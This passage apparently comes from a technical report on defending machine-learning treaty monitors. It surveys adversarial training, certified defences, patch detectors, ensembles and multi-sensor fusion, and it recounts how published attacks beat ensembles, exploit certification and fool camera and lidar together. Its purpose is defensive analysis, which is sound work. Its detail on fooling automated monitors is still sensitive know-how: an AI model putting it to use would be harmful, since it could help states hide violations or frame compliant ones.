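Operators can also require more than a majority for an alarm. If the threshold is 188 of the 250 votes, a lawful site with 105 votes for "violation" tolerates 82 poisoned examples, up from 20. But a real violation with 200 votes then tolerates only 12 examples meant to hide it, down from 74.

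Grouping the images by supplier would guard more directly against a dishonest supplier. If all the images from one company or government go to the same model, that supplier controls one vote, however many images it sends. But a treaty monitor may have only a dozen suppliers, and a model trained on one supplier's images may learn the quirks of that supplier's camera instead of what violations look like.

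However the groups are formed, the guarantee assumes that the models share nothing else. If all 250 start from the same pretrained model, as scarce data would encourage, someone who has poisoned that model can change every vote at once.

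## Hardened classifiers and ensembles of models

Voting among models limits the damage from poisoned data, but a single pattern in the scene can still fool every model. To resist such patterns without adding a sensor, a monitoring agency can train its classifier on attacked images, prove that small changes to an image can't alter the answer, search images for signs of tampering, or run several models on the same image. Most experiments on these defences measure whether a model still labels everyday photographs correctly, so they count false detections and missed objects together.

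### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the software attacks the current version of the model at every step, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. The standard version, which Madry and colleagues set out in 2017, minimises

average over training examples of [ the largest loss(f(x + δ), y) for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here y is the correct label and ε is the most that the attack may change any one pixel.

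The linear classifier from earlier had 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and changing every pixel by 0.03 moved its raw score by 3. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε can always move the raw score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so adversarial training penalizes every weight. The classifier keeps only the weights on pixels that carry strong evidence. If it kept 1,000 weights, the same attack would move the raw score by only 0.3, and the empty yard's "violation" probability would rise from 0.12 to 0.15 instead of 0.73. But the 9,000 discarded pixels each carried a little real evidence too, and without it the classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

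RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures this trade-off by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose when hardened, counts 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, the newest from 2024, and 30 on its ImageNet list. The table shows one of the strongest models from each list, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) for CIFAR-10 and by Liu and colleagues (2023) for ImageNet.

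| Images | Change allowed per pixel (brightness steps) | Best ordinary models, unaltered images | Hardened model, unaltered images | Hardened model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | about 99.5% | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet | 4 | about 91% | 78.9% | 59.6% |

Ordinary models have close to zero accuracy under these attacks, so the gain is large. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that more data and computing power would raise accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, where it would level off because the attacks alter some images so much that people misread them too.

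The accuracy lost by hardening a classifier would be a serious problem in treaty monitoring. If the error rate on ordinary images rose as much as it did on CIFAR-10, from 0.5% to 6.3%, then 10,000 ordinary images a year would produce 630 accidental false alarms instead of 50. The operators could raise the alarm threshold to compensate, but they would then miss more violations.

The hardened model also does not stop a persistent attacker. The attack changed the model's label on 21% of the CIFAR-10 images that it had labelled correctly. If a two-label monitor were equally vulnerable, each such change to an ordinary image would be a false alarm, and an attacker who altered ten independent images would have a 91% chance of causing at least one. Real monitoring images may be easier or harder to protect than CIFAR-10.

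Hardening also protects a model only against the kinds of change it was trained on. Training on changes of eight brightness steps, for example, does not prepare a model for a patch that turns pixels from black to white. Operators could add patches to the training images, but they would have to put some on empty ground. Otherwise the model could learn that a patch means a vehicle, the same risk as with RAND's radar reflectors.

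### Defences that only confuse the attack

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, although it scales poorly to large models. Few other defences have done as well. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues got past seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), though the designers of nearly all thirteen had already tested them against some adaptive attack.

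Many of the broken defences left the model about as vulnerable as before and only distorted the gradient, so standard attacks searched in the wrong direction. One of the thirteen, by Verma and Swami, was a set of classifiers that each answered a different yes-or-no question about the image. It reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess among ten labels. The 40% was therefore evidence that the attack had not searched properly. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the calculations that were blocking the attack, accuracy at a change of 0.031 per pixel fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

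Obscuring a monitor's gradient gives little protection from an attacker who builds a substitute model, because the attacker can use the substitute's gradient instead. Tramèr and colleagues stress that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so an agency that has tested its monitor only with a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack has done the minimum.

Wendt compares the situation to the early years of spam, when attackers beat every filter, and expects defenders of machine learning to build a toolkit in the same way. The comparison may be too hopeful for treaty monitoring, because spam filters improve by receiving enormous numbers of real attacks every day. A treaty monitor might receive none for years, and its operators might not recognise one when it came.

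### Guarantees within a radius

A mathematical proof can settle the matter for small changes. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put in its current form in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. If the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no alteration shorter than R can change the answer, where

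R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

In this formula, σ is the strength of the noise on the scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The method works because the noisy copies of an altered image mostly overlap with the noisy copies of the original, so the share of copies with each label can't change abruptly. An alteration of length d can't reduce the 90% share below Φ(1.28 − d / 0.25). This limit is 74% for d = 0.16 and 50% for d = 0.32.

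The guarantee also helps an analyst who has received an alarm. If the smoothed classifier reports a violation with a radius of 0.32, it would have given the same answer for every image within that distance of the one it received. The analyst can therefore rule out tampering smaller than 0.32 as the cause of the alarm, because the original image would have triggered it too. The partition-and-vote guarantee likewise lets the analyst rule out poisoning by up to the certified number of training examples.

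But a radius of 0.32 is very small. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, it allows each to change by 0.0032, less than one brightness step. The perturbation in the linear example has a length of 3, about nine times the radius. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the right label for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, which is about a third of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over an image's 150,000 values.

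The radius offers almost no guarantee against a patch. *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* (2023) explains that patch attacks limit how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. Changing every pixel in a 50 by 50 patch by 0.5 gives a perturbation of length 25, or 78 times the radius. Guaranteeing that distance at the same probabilities would require noise about twenty times as strong as the difference between black and white, and no classifier could recognise anything in the picture.

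An attacker can also exploit the guarantee itself. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes smooth changes that are large in measured distance but hard for people to see. The altered image lies so far from the original that the certified radius around it doesn't include the original, and the defence certifies a wrong label. In a treaty monitor, this could produce a false alarm that is certified as robust.

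### Guarantees against patches

Other guarantees rely on a patch touching only part of the picture. In 2020 Levine and Feizi, who also proposed the partition-and-vote defence, adapted the idea to images. A classifier votes on the label from one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time, and the band shifts by one pixel between votes. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 bands of width s, so it can't change the result if the winning label leads by more than twice that many votes.

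The table applies this to an image 224 pixels wide, with bands of 20 pixels and a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres. This gives 224 votes if the bands wrap around the edge.

| Width of the patch on the ground | Width in pixels | Bands it can touch | Votes that "no violation" needs for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 7 | 26 | 139 of 224 |
| 15 m | 50 | 69 | 182 of 224 |
| 48 m | 160 | 179 | No number is enough |

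On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's classifier guaranteed the right label for about 58% of images against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and it was 84% accurate on unaltered images. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method, blanks out one part of the image at a time, so that at least one blank covers the whole patch and the rest of the image can be classified without it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal report that it achieves 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet and guarantees the right label for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

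A square patch covering 2% of an image 224 pixels on each side is about 32 pixels wide, or 9.5 metres in a sharp satellite image. The smaller of RAND's patterns would cover half the image. The field trials suggest that small patterns fail from a distance, so the guarantees are strongest for the patches least likely to work. They would matter more for low-altitude drone images and for cameras inside plants, where a small patch can still fill many pixels.

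These methods also suit labels that describe a whole scene, such as the type of a building that fills the frame, but not searches for small objects. A lorry 15 pixels long appears in at most 34 of the 224 bands, so a majority of bands would never detect one.

No defense can guarantee that a patch as large as a vehicle won't cause a false detection, because the patch can carry a picture of a vehicle, and an object detector can't ignore that picture without ignoring real vehicles too. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, the defenses that Xiang and colleagues developed for detectors, offer guarantees against hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real object. ObjectSeeker blanks out parts of the image in turn and pools the objects it finds in all the copies, which makes a real object harder to hide but doesn't remove a false one.

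### Looking for the manipulation itself

An agency can train a second model to find adversarial patterns instead of making the classifier resist them. Sandia did this with a Fourier-transform check for perturbations spread across a whole image. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, did it for patches, all of which were designed to hide objects or to disguise one type of vehicle as another.

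He pasted ten published patches onto satellite pictures of aircraft and trained a detector to find the patches. The detector's F1 score was 0.999 out of 1. He then made 24 new patches for drone pictures of cars, vans, lorries and buses, varying their size and transparency to try to make some harder to spot. These patches cut the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of them had an average F1 of 0.68 over all 24, so the patches were easier to find than the unpatched vehicles.

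The patch detector did much worse on some patches than that average suggests. It averaged 0.75 on the ten patches used in training and 0.64 on the other fourteen. It scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, one of which had cut vehicle detection to 0.25, the lowest of any patch. Van Etten suspects that the detector missed them because they differ so much from the coloured patches used in training. That may not be the whole reason, because it scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on other patches that his tables label as grey, including four that were not used in training.

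Larger and more opaque patches fooled the vehicle detector better but were easier to find. This trade-off should be worse for someone trying to make a model report a nonexistent object in a satellite image, because the pattern has to be very large. Van Etten left this attack to later work, and asked whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a model report a full car park.

Finding a patch can show an analyst where to look for a hidden launcher, or explain a false alarm so that the analyst can dismiss it. But software should not automatically dismiss alarms when it detects a patch, since a cheating state could then place one beside a real launcher to get a true alarm dismissed. Nor should every patch raise its own alarm, because anyone could then flood the reviewers by printing more patches. The safest use of a patch detector is probably to attach a note to alarms that the main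 classifier has already raised.

Zaveri and Maiya (2026), in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, carried out the broadest comparison of manipulation detectors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre. They trained 20 types of model, some pretrained on satellite images and some linking images to text, to recognise three kinds of tampering: AI-generated changes, patches and subtle changes to pixel values. The models could usually tell images with AI-generated changes or patches from authentic ones when the test images resembled the training images. They mostly erred by confusing authentic images with subtly altered ones, and did worse on new variants of an attack and on images from other sources.

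Such confusion can occur in either direction, and its effect depends on how rare tampering is. Zaveri and Maiya used equal numbers of each class, whereas almost every image an inspectorate buys is authentic. If a manipulation detector wrongly flagged 2% of authentic images, it would cast doubt on 56 of the 2,800 images the IAEA buys in a year, even if none had been altered. A state facing a true accusation would gladly cite such a flag in its defense.

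### Several models on the same image

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging their scores or taking a vote, in the hope that an attack built on one model will fail on the others. How much this helps depends on how often attacks transfer between models and on how many models must agree before the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the attacker builds a pattern against one of three models, and it fools each of the other two 40% of the time, independently. Goodfellow and colleagues found about that rate between their two networks.

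| Models that must report an object to raise an alarm | Success of a pattern that invents an object | Success of a pattern that hides one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 100% | 16% |
| 2 of 3 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 of 3 | 16% | 100% |

Requiring all three models to agree before raising an alarm protects a compliant state well, but it leaves a violation as easy to hide as it was with a single model. The table also overstates the ensemble's robustness, because an attacker who knows all three models has no reason to attack only one.

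He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker aims at all of them. Against an ensemble, the attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c × [the sum of every model's penalty for not giving the target label]

One of the ensembles that Warren He and colleagues attacked had 21 classifiers of handwritten digits: a generalist and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. For each image they picked a wrong digit at random, and every time they found an alteration that made the generalist and all the relevant specialists agree on that digit. This resembles a false alarm more closely than most published tests do, since the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance. The alteration had to be 81% larger than for a single classifier, but people could still hardly notice it.

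Another defence compared a model's answers for an image and two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed, and flagged the image if the answers disagreed. Attacks by He and colleagues again succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, their altered images had a lower average disagreement score (0.168) than the originals (0.225), so by this measure the altered images appeared more trustworthy.

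They also combined three manipulation detectors from different research groups and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The average size of the alteration needed for a successful attack rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. This is partly because examples built to fool one detector can also fool others. Examples built against one of the three fooled the other two 51% and 92% of the time, although examples built against another did so only 21% and 18% of the time.

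Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to reduce transfer by training the models together. They left the models free to agree on the right label and pushed them to disagree about the wrong ones. If a picture shows a dog, one network might put its remaining probability on "car", "frog" and "ship", and another on "plane", "truck" and "cat". A change that pushes the first network towards "frog" should then push the second somewhere else. The training measures this diversity as

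det(MᵀM)

where each column of M holds one network's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when the columns are at right angles, meaning that the networks share no wrong label, and 0 when two networks spread their doubts in the same way.

An ensemble of three networks trained this way was slightly more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary ensemble, with an error rate of 6.56% against 6.78%. Under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.01, it was 48.4% accurate, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble. Its individual networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the gain was much smaller, with 18.3% accuracy against 11.7%.

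The method can't work for a monitor whose only labels are "violation" and "no violation". With only one possible wrong label for each input, every column of M is a single number equal to 1, so the determinant is always 0 and there is no diversity to increase. Even with more labels, the gain depended on a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released ensemble with the same limit of 0.01, and until the last stage they changed little more than the attack's settings.

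| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Different attack added, starting from misclassified images | 5% |
| Several more attempts with that attack | 0% |

Most of the drop came from running the attack longer, which requires only more computing time. Tramèr and colleagues also defeated an ensemble of three networks that used different levels of numerical precision and took a majority vote. They simply attacked the average of the three outputs, which cut accuracy to 1.5%, even though fooling two of the networks would have been enough.

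Two years after this result, Zhang and colleagues at RAND nevertheless called ensembles "a powerful countermeasure" in a 2022 report, citing Pang and colleagues as the evidence. Their recommendation to combine different sensors doesn't depend on that evidence, because it rests on a separate argument that a pattern made for a camera won't affect a radar.

A RAND experiment gives a further reason for caution about using several models trained on limited data. Zhang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model on all the data and three others on a third of the data each. Under the same black-box attack, the single model was 18% accurate and the three were 10% to 12% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten labels. The test doesn't show how a vote among the three would have performed, because RAND's idea was to use one model and keep the others in reserve in case an enemy stole it. But models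 this weak are a poor basis for a vote. This is a problem for monitors because splitting the reference data limits the effect of poisoned examples but also leaves each model with less training data.

Work since 2024 has not changed the earlier findings much. *CARE* (2024), an evaluation of classifiers for cybersecurity, concludes that combining models doesn't guarantee robustness and that an adaptive attack easily beats a simple ensemble. It reports better results from adversarially training the whole ensemble and searching for the best weight for each member.

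A more ambitious design, called "Ensemble everything everywhere", combined the outputs of a network's inner layers at several image resolutions. It did well against AutoAttack, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a stronger adaptive attack and concludes that the design does not withstand worst-case changes to an image.

The same paper discusses a property that this design shares with adversarially trained models and that matters for false alarms. When an attacker starts from a blank image and may change it without limit to make the model report a cat, the result has cat-like features, whereas with an ordinary network it tends to look like noise. To make a monitor built this way report a missile launcher on an empty roof, an attacker free to make large changes would end up drawing something like a missile launcher. That would hinder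 a state that wanted to discredit the software with meaningless coloured squares, but not an attacker who planned to use a decoy.

### Models that differ enough to matter

The members of the ensembles that failed differed in features such as starting weights, numerical precision or the set of digits they learned, but these differences may be too superficial to protect the ensemble. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data that help to predict the label but that people don't notice. If so, models trained on the same data will tend to rely on the same patterns, whatever their design. RAND's transfer experiment is consistent with this, since guessing the model's design wrongly or using separate training data weakened the attack by only five or six percentage points.

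*Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes several ways to make the models in an ensemble differ, including training each model on adversarial examples built against the others. *ATHENA* (2020) argues for using many models. It trains each classifier on a differently transformed version of the images and finds that two or three transformations can't cover every kind of attack, but that many weak defences can complement one another. The ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues broke by averaging or by running the attack for longer had only three members, so they don't refute this directly. The ensemble of 21 classifiers for digits is stronger evidence against it, because each extra model only added one term to the attacker's sum.

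Secret differences may help more than known ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that scrambled each image's pixels in a way that would be hard for an attacker to copy. Attacks became much less effective, but the model's accuracy fell by 20%. The protection lasts only while the scrambling rule stays secret, because an attacker who learns the rule can include it when calculating an attack.

An ensemble could also combine models that measure different things in the same image. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining neural networks with older image-processing methods that look for features chosen by people, though they warn that researchers have fooled those methods too, at least with digital changes to the image.

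A program that checks the shadow of each reported launcher may be worth adding, because it would use a physical fact about the scene that the classifier's training labels don't contain. On level ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(a) when the sun is at an angle a above the horizon. With the sun at 40 degrees, a launcher 3.5 metres tall casts a shadow of about 4.2 metres, or 14 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel. A flat pattern casts no shadow, and a painted shadow has the right length and direction only at certain times. The check would fail under cloud, and a three-dimensional dummy would pass it.

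To judge how diverse an ensemble is, agencies should attack all its models together and measure how much larger the alteration must be than for the strongest model alone. This is a better test than comparing the models' designs. He and colleagues found that fooling the combined manipulation detectors took only a slightly larger alteration. For physical patterns, the equivalent test is whether one printed pattern can fool every model at once, at the size and distance the monitor would encounter.

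## Cross-checking between different kinds of sensor

The models in an ensemble all work from the same image, so one pattern can fool them all. A monitor can also compare different kinds of evidence about a site, such as a photograph, a radar image and an intercepted radio signal. How well this protects a compliant state from false alarms depends on the rule for combining the evidence and on whether one cause can mislead every sensor.

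### Votes among three sensors

Suppose an attacker tries to make three sensors report a missile launcher that isn't there, and has a 0.3 chance of fooling each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of fooling all three is 0.3³ = 0.027, the chance of fooling at least two is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, and the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. Suppose also that each sensor detects a real launcher 90% of the time.

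| Sensors that must report a launcher | False alarm, independent failures | Real launcher missed | False alarm, if there is also a 10% chance that one cause fools all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 66% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Two of three | 22% | 3% | 29% |
| All three | 3% | 27% | 12% |

A single sensor would give a false alarm 30% of the time and miss 10% of real launchers. Only the two-of-three rule improves on both figures. The any-sensor rule more than doubles the attacker's chance of causing a false alarm, and the all-three rule nearly triples the share of real launchers missed.

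The last column matters most for the strictest rule. Its false-alarm rate rises from 3% to 12%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.124. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. If q is the chance of a common cause and p is the chance of fooling each of n sensors separately, the chance of fooling all of them is

q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

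Adding a fourth sensor would lower the figure only from 12.4% to 10.7%, and no number of sensors could bring it below 10%. Keeping three sensors but halving the chance of a common cause would lower it to 7.6%. An agency may therefore gain more by removing a shared weakness than by buying another sensor.

Common causes similarly weaken the any-sensor rule when somebody wants to hide a launcher. If there is a 10% chance that one cause blinds all three sensors, the rule misses about 10% of real launchers instead of 0.1%.

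### What different sensors can have in common

Shared reference data is probably the easiest cause to overlook when two kinds of sensor give the same false alarm. An agency needs labels for both its radar images and its photographs, and may take both sets from one list of known sites. If the list wrongly describes a lawful depot as a missile base, both classifiers learn to treat the depot's layout as a sign of a violation. Both then flag similar lawful depots, even though the sensors work perfectly.

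A pretrained model from one supplier creates the same problem if it processes both photographs and radar images, because a backdoor in it could affect both. Data from different sensors may also travel along one route. In *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, Plachinda and Reyes (2022) consider the large, varied streams of remote readings that the IAEA analyses. An intruder who intercepts a stream could alter it so that a model's predictions no longer match what the plant is doing. Their example is a state hiding the diversion of material, but the same access would let an intruder add matching signs of a violation to several instruments' readings.

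Cueing, where one sensor's report determines where another looks, also links their errors. Radar images of every site would cost too much, so an agency might order one only after a photograph raises suspicion. If the radar software then uses a lower threshold because the site is already suspect, the attacker's chance of fooling it might rise from 30% to 50%. With a 30% chance of fooling the photograph software, the chance of fooling both would rise from 9% to 15%. A launcher missing from the photograph would never get a radar image, so the radar can only cancel alarms, not raise them. To limit the effect on false alarms, the agency can keep the radar threshold fixed and not tell the radar analysts what the photograph showed.

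A physical decoy needs no weakness in the software. The table gives a rough judgement of which evidence each method could falsify, based on what each sensor measures.

| Method | Photograph | Infrared image | Radar image | Radio intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large printed pattern | Possibly | Only with suitable materials | No | No |
| Forged radar echoes | No | No | Yes | No, and it might reveal the transmitter |
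| Drone controller switched on without a drone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dummy launcher with a metal skin and a heater | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it carries a transmitter |
| Forged files at the agency's data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fourth imaging sensor adds little against a good dummy. The agency would do better to look for evidence that a dummy lacks, such as a heavy vehicle's tyre tracks or weeks of ordinary activity around the vehicle.

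### Adding scores instead of counting votes

A vote ignores the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99. Software can keep that information by converting each score s to log-odds, adding them up and converting the total L back to a score:

L = sum over sensors of ln(s / (1 − s)), combined score = 1 / (1 + e^−L)

When a monitor combines sensor scores by adding their log-odds, a score of 0.5 contributes nothing, a score of 0.1 contributes −2.2, and a score of 0.999 contributes +6.9. One score of 0.999 therefore outweighs two scores of 0.1. The total is 6.9 − 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.5, which gives a combined score of 0.92. At a threshold of 0.80, the monitor would raise an alarm even though two of its three sensors found nothing. An attacker who knows one classifier well can often produce a score as extreme as 0.999.

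The remedy is to limit each contribution. With a limit of 3 in either direction, the same scores give 3 − 2.2 − 2.2 = −1.4, or a combined score of 0.20.

| Scores from three sensors | Combined, no limit | Combined, each contribution limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 0.999, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0.999, 0.999, 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

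The limit fails in the second row, where the other two sensors provide no evidence either way. This could happen on a cloudy day at a site with no radio traffic, and an attacker who forges radar echoes could wait for such a day. An alarm threshold above 0.953, the score for a contribution of 3, would stop any sensor from raising an alarm on its own. However, the monitor would then miss a violation that only one of its sensors can detect.

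Adding log-odds also assumes that each score comes from separate evidence. If the camera and radar classifiers learned from the same mislabelled depot, and each scores a similar site 0.9, the sum counts one mistake twice and gives a combined score of 0.99.

The sum above also assumes that half of all sites hide a launcher. If the true figure is one site in a thousand, the software should add ln(1/999) = −6.9 to the sum. The fooled sensor in the first row would then produce a combined score of 0.01 even without a limit, but three sensors that were not fooled, each scoring 0.9, would produce only 0.42. A realistic starting figure protects compliant states well, but an agency that fears missed violations will be tempted to leave it out.

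### RAND's argument and a crash in Arizona

The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues considers a hypothetical military search for one valuable target using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Software combines the detections, and people review whatever it reports. The study argues that adversarial attacks work on one kind of sensor at a time, since a printed pattern on the target would not affect a radar. An adversary without access to the computer network would have to deceive three kinds of sensor at once. The study supports this argument with a hypothetical case rather than an experiment. The argument is about hiding a target, but it applies equally to a pattern that makes a sensor system detect an object that isn't there.

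In March 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving software hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, and the software assumed that any object it classified as "other" was standing still. It therefore did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path.

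Zhang and colleagues infer that the system relied on whichever sensor had the latest detection instead of combining its sensors. They add that a majority vote would also have failed, because two of the three sensor systems didn't identify her correctly. This was a common-cause failure without an attacker, in which an unusual scene was difficult for more than one sensor.

They recommend keeping a running model of the objects in a scene and matching each new detection to an existing object, whatever its current label. Uber later made its software keep an object's past positions when the label changes, and the Safety Board reported that the change would have prevented the collision.

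A model that combines detections from different sensors would help a treaty monitor more than a persistence rule, which only counts repeated detections. A real launcher arrives by road, and other sensors should detect it in the same place. A launcher that appears in one radar image, with no vehicle in photographs from the days before and after, is suspect. The model must also lower its confidence each time a sensor covers the site and detects nothing. Otherwise, one false detection could stay on the record long after its cause has gone.

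### One object that misleads two sensors

In 2022, RAND published its claim that attacks stay within one kind of sensor, but a counterexample already existed. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for a single object that self-driving software would miss with both sensors. Changing the object's colour would not work, because colour barely affects lidar, but changing its shape moves the lidar points and also alters the pixels in the photograph.

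Researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface until the software failed to detect it. In tests on recorded driving scenes, the altered objects escaped detection more than 90% of the time. The researchers then 3D-printed the objects. A lidar on a real car missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene the object escaped both the camera and the lidar at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. The attack assumed full knowledge of the software, but objects designed to fool one system also fooled others about 75% of the time.

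This is strong physical evidence about hiding objects. To cause a false alarm, an attacker would need a shape that people recognize as farm machinery but software classifies as a launcher. Cao and colleagues did not attempt that. Using two sensors would constrain this attack more than it constrains hiding, because the shape would have to resemble a launcher in both kinds of data, not just fail to resemble a cone.

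The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object that combines smooth metal to deflect radar, a coloured patch to mislead the camera and reflective surfaces to interfere with lidar. Such objects can hide a vehicle from all three sensors when placed in the right positions.

Cameras for visible and infrared light are more relevant to aircraft and drones that watch a site by day and night. An infrared camera records heat radiation, and the power that a surface emits per square metre is

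j = ε × σ × T⁴

where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a constant and ε is the emissivity, a property of the material between 0 and 1. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90. At equal temperature, ceramic therefore emits six times as much as aluminium in any weather.

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in *MEC-Patch* to design a patch that affects both cameras. They arrange pieces of different materials in a dartboard pattern, using an evolutionary search that repeatedly varies the best designs so far. The patch covers at most 30% of the box around the target. In digital tests on three collections of paired images, detectors failed to recognise 64% to 86% of the targets. Across simulated scenes such as snow, desert and a city at night, they failed to recognise 54% to 59%, compared with 15% to 21% for an older method.

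The formula leaves out the heat radiation that a metal plate reflects from its surroundings, which Huang and colleagues treat as minor when the target is warmer than its environment. A parked vehicle at air temperature may not meet that condition, which would reduce the contrast between the materials. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses a simpler approach, relying on how printed colours appear in infrared. According to the paper, a single foam board is enough and the patch works in the real world.

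These patches hide objects, partly by disrupting the evidence that a real object gives off. A fake vehicle has to produce all of that evidence in both images. A flat sheet cut to the outline of a lorry, in materials of contrasting emissivity, might do this when seen from directly above, but it would then be a decoy that works on both sensors and would not need an optimised pattern.

Another attack on paired cameras exploits the assumption that both record an object in the same place. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* that patches which change only an object's appearance often leave enough evidence in one of the two images for a detector to find it. They therefore also shifted the object slightly in the infrared image. In one series of tests, this shift raised the share of vehicles that went undetected from 44% to 60%. The full method reached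 57% to 87% across four image datasets and three detectors.

One of their comparisons used drone images edited to shift the vehicle by up to a few dozen pixels, imitating two cameras that photograph a moving target at slightly different times. One detector found nothing at the vehicle's true position 94% of the time, but found nothing at either the true or the shifted position only 78% of the time. In roughly 15% of cases, then, it apparently reported a real vehicle in the wrong place. An attacker would need access to the image files to shift a parked lorry in this way.

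### An invented object in two kinds of data

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested an appearing attack on a self-driving car's camera and lidar together. The hypothetical attacker projects an infrared pattern that the camera records as an object, and sends false signals that make the lidar record a cluster of points in the same place. The software projects every lidar point onto the camera image and gives it the colour at that spot, so the two forgeries have to line up. They also have to arrive within the same cycle, about a tenth of a second.

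They inserted copies of cars and pedestrians from other scenes into 400 recorded scenes, at distances of 20 to 40 metres, rather than building the equipment. They counted a success when the detector reported the object in the right place with a score above 0.5.

| Invented object | Detected | Average score when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 (88%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 (83%) | 0.56 |

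The result shows that software accepts forged data when two sensors agree, which is unsurprising when the forgeries are copies of real objects. It doesn't show how often an attacker could produce such data outdoors. It is also unclear how much the camera image contributed, because the system's detector, PointPillars, is designed for lidar points alone. The falsely detected pedestrians had a median score of 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 would have removed about half of them.

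A treaty monitor's photograph and radar image usually come from different satellites, hours or days apart, so an attacker doesn't need to forge both at the same moment. But the forgeries have to show the same object in the same place on both passes. A transmitter that forges a launcher's radar echoes leaves nothing for a camera to photograph, so the attacker would need a dummy launcher on the ground. If the dummy also fooled the radar, the transmitter would be unnecessary.

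### Attacks on the combination through one sensor

The benefit of using several sensors depends on the stage at which the software combines them. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own classifier, and a rule combines their answers. In feature-level fusion, one neural network merges partly processed data from all the sensors and gives a single answer. Feature-level fusion is usually more accurate, but it doesn't produce a separate answer for each sensor, so nobody can check how many sensors agree.

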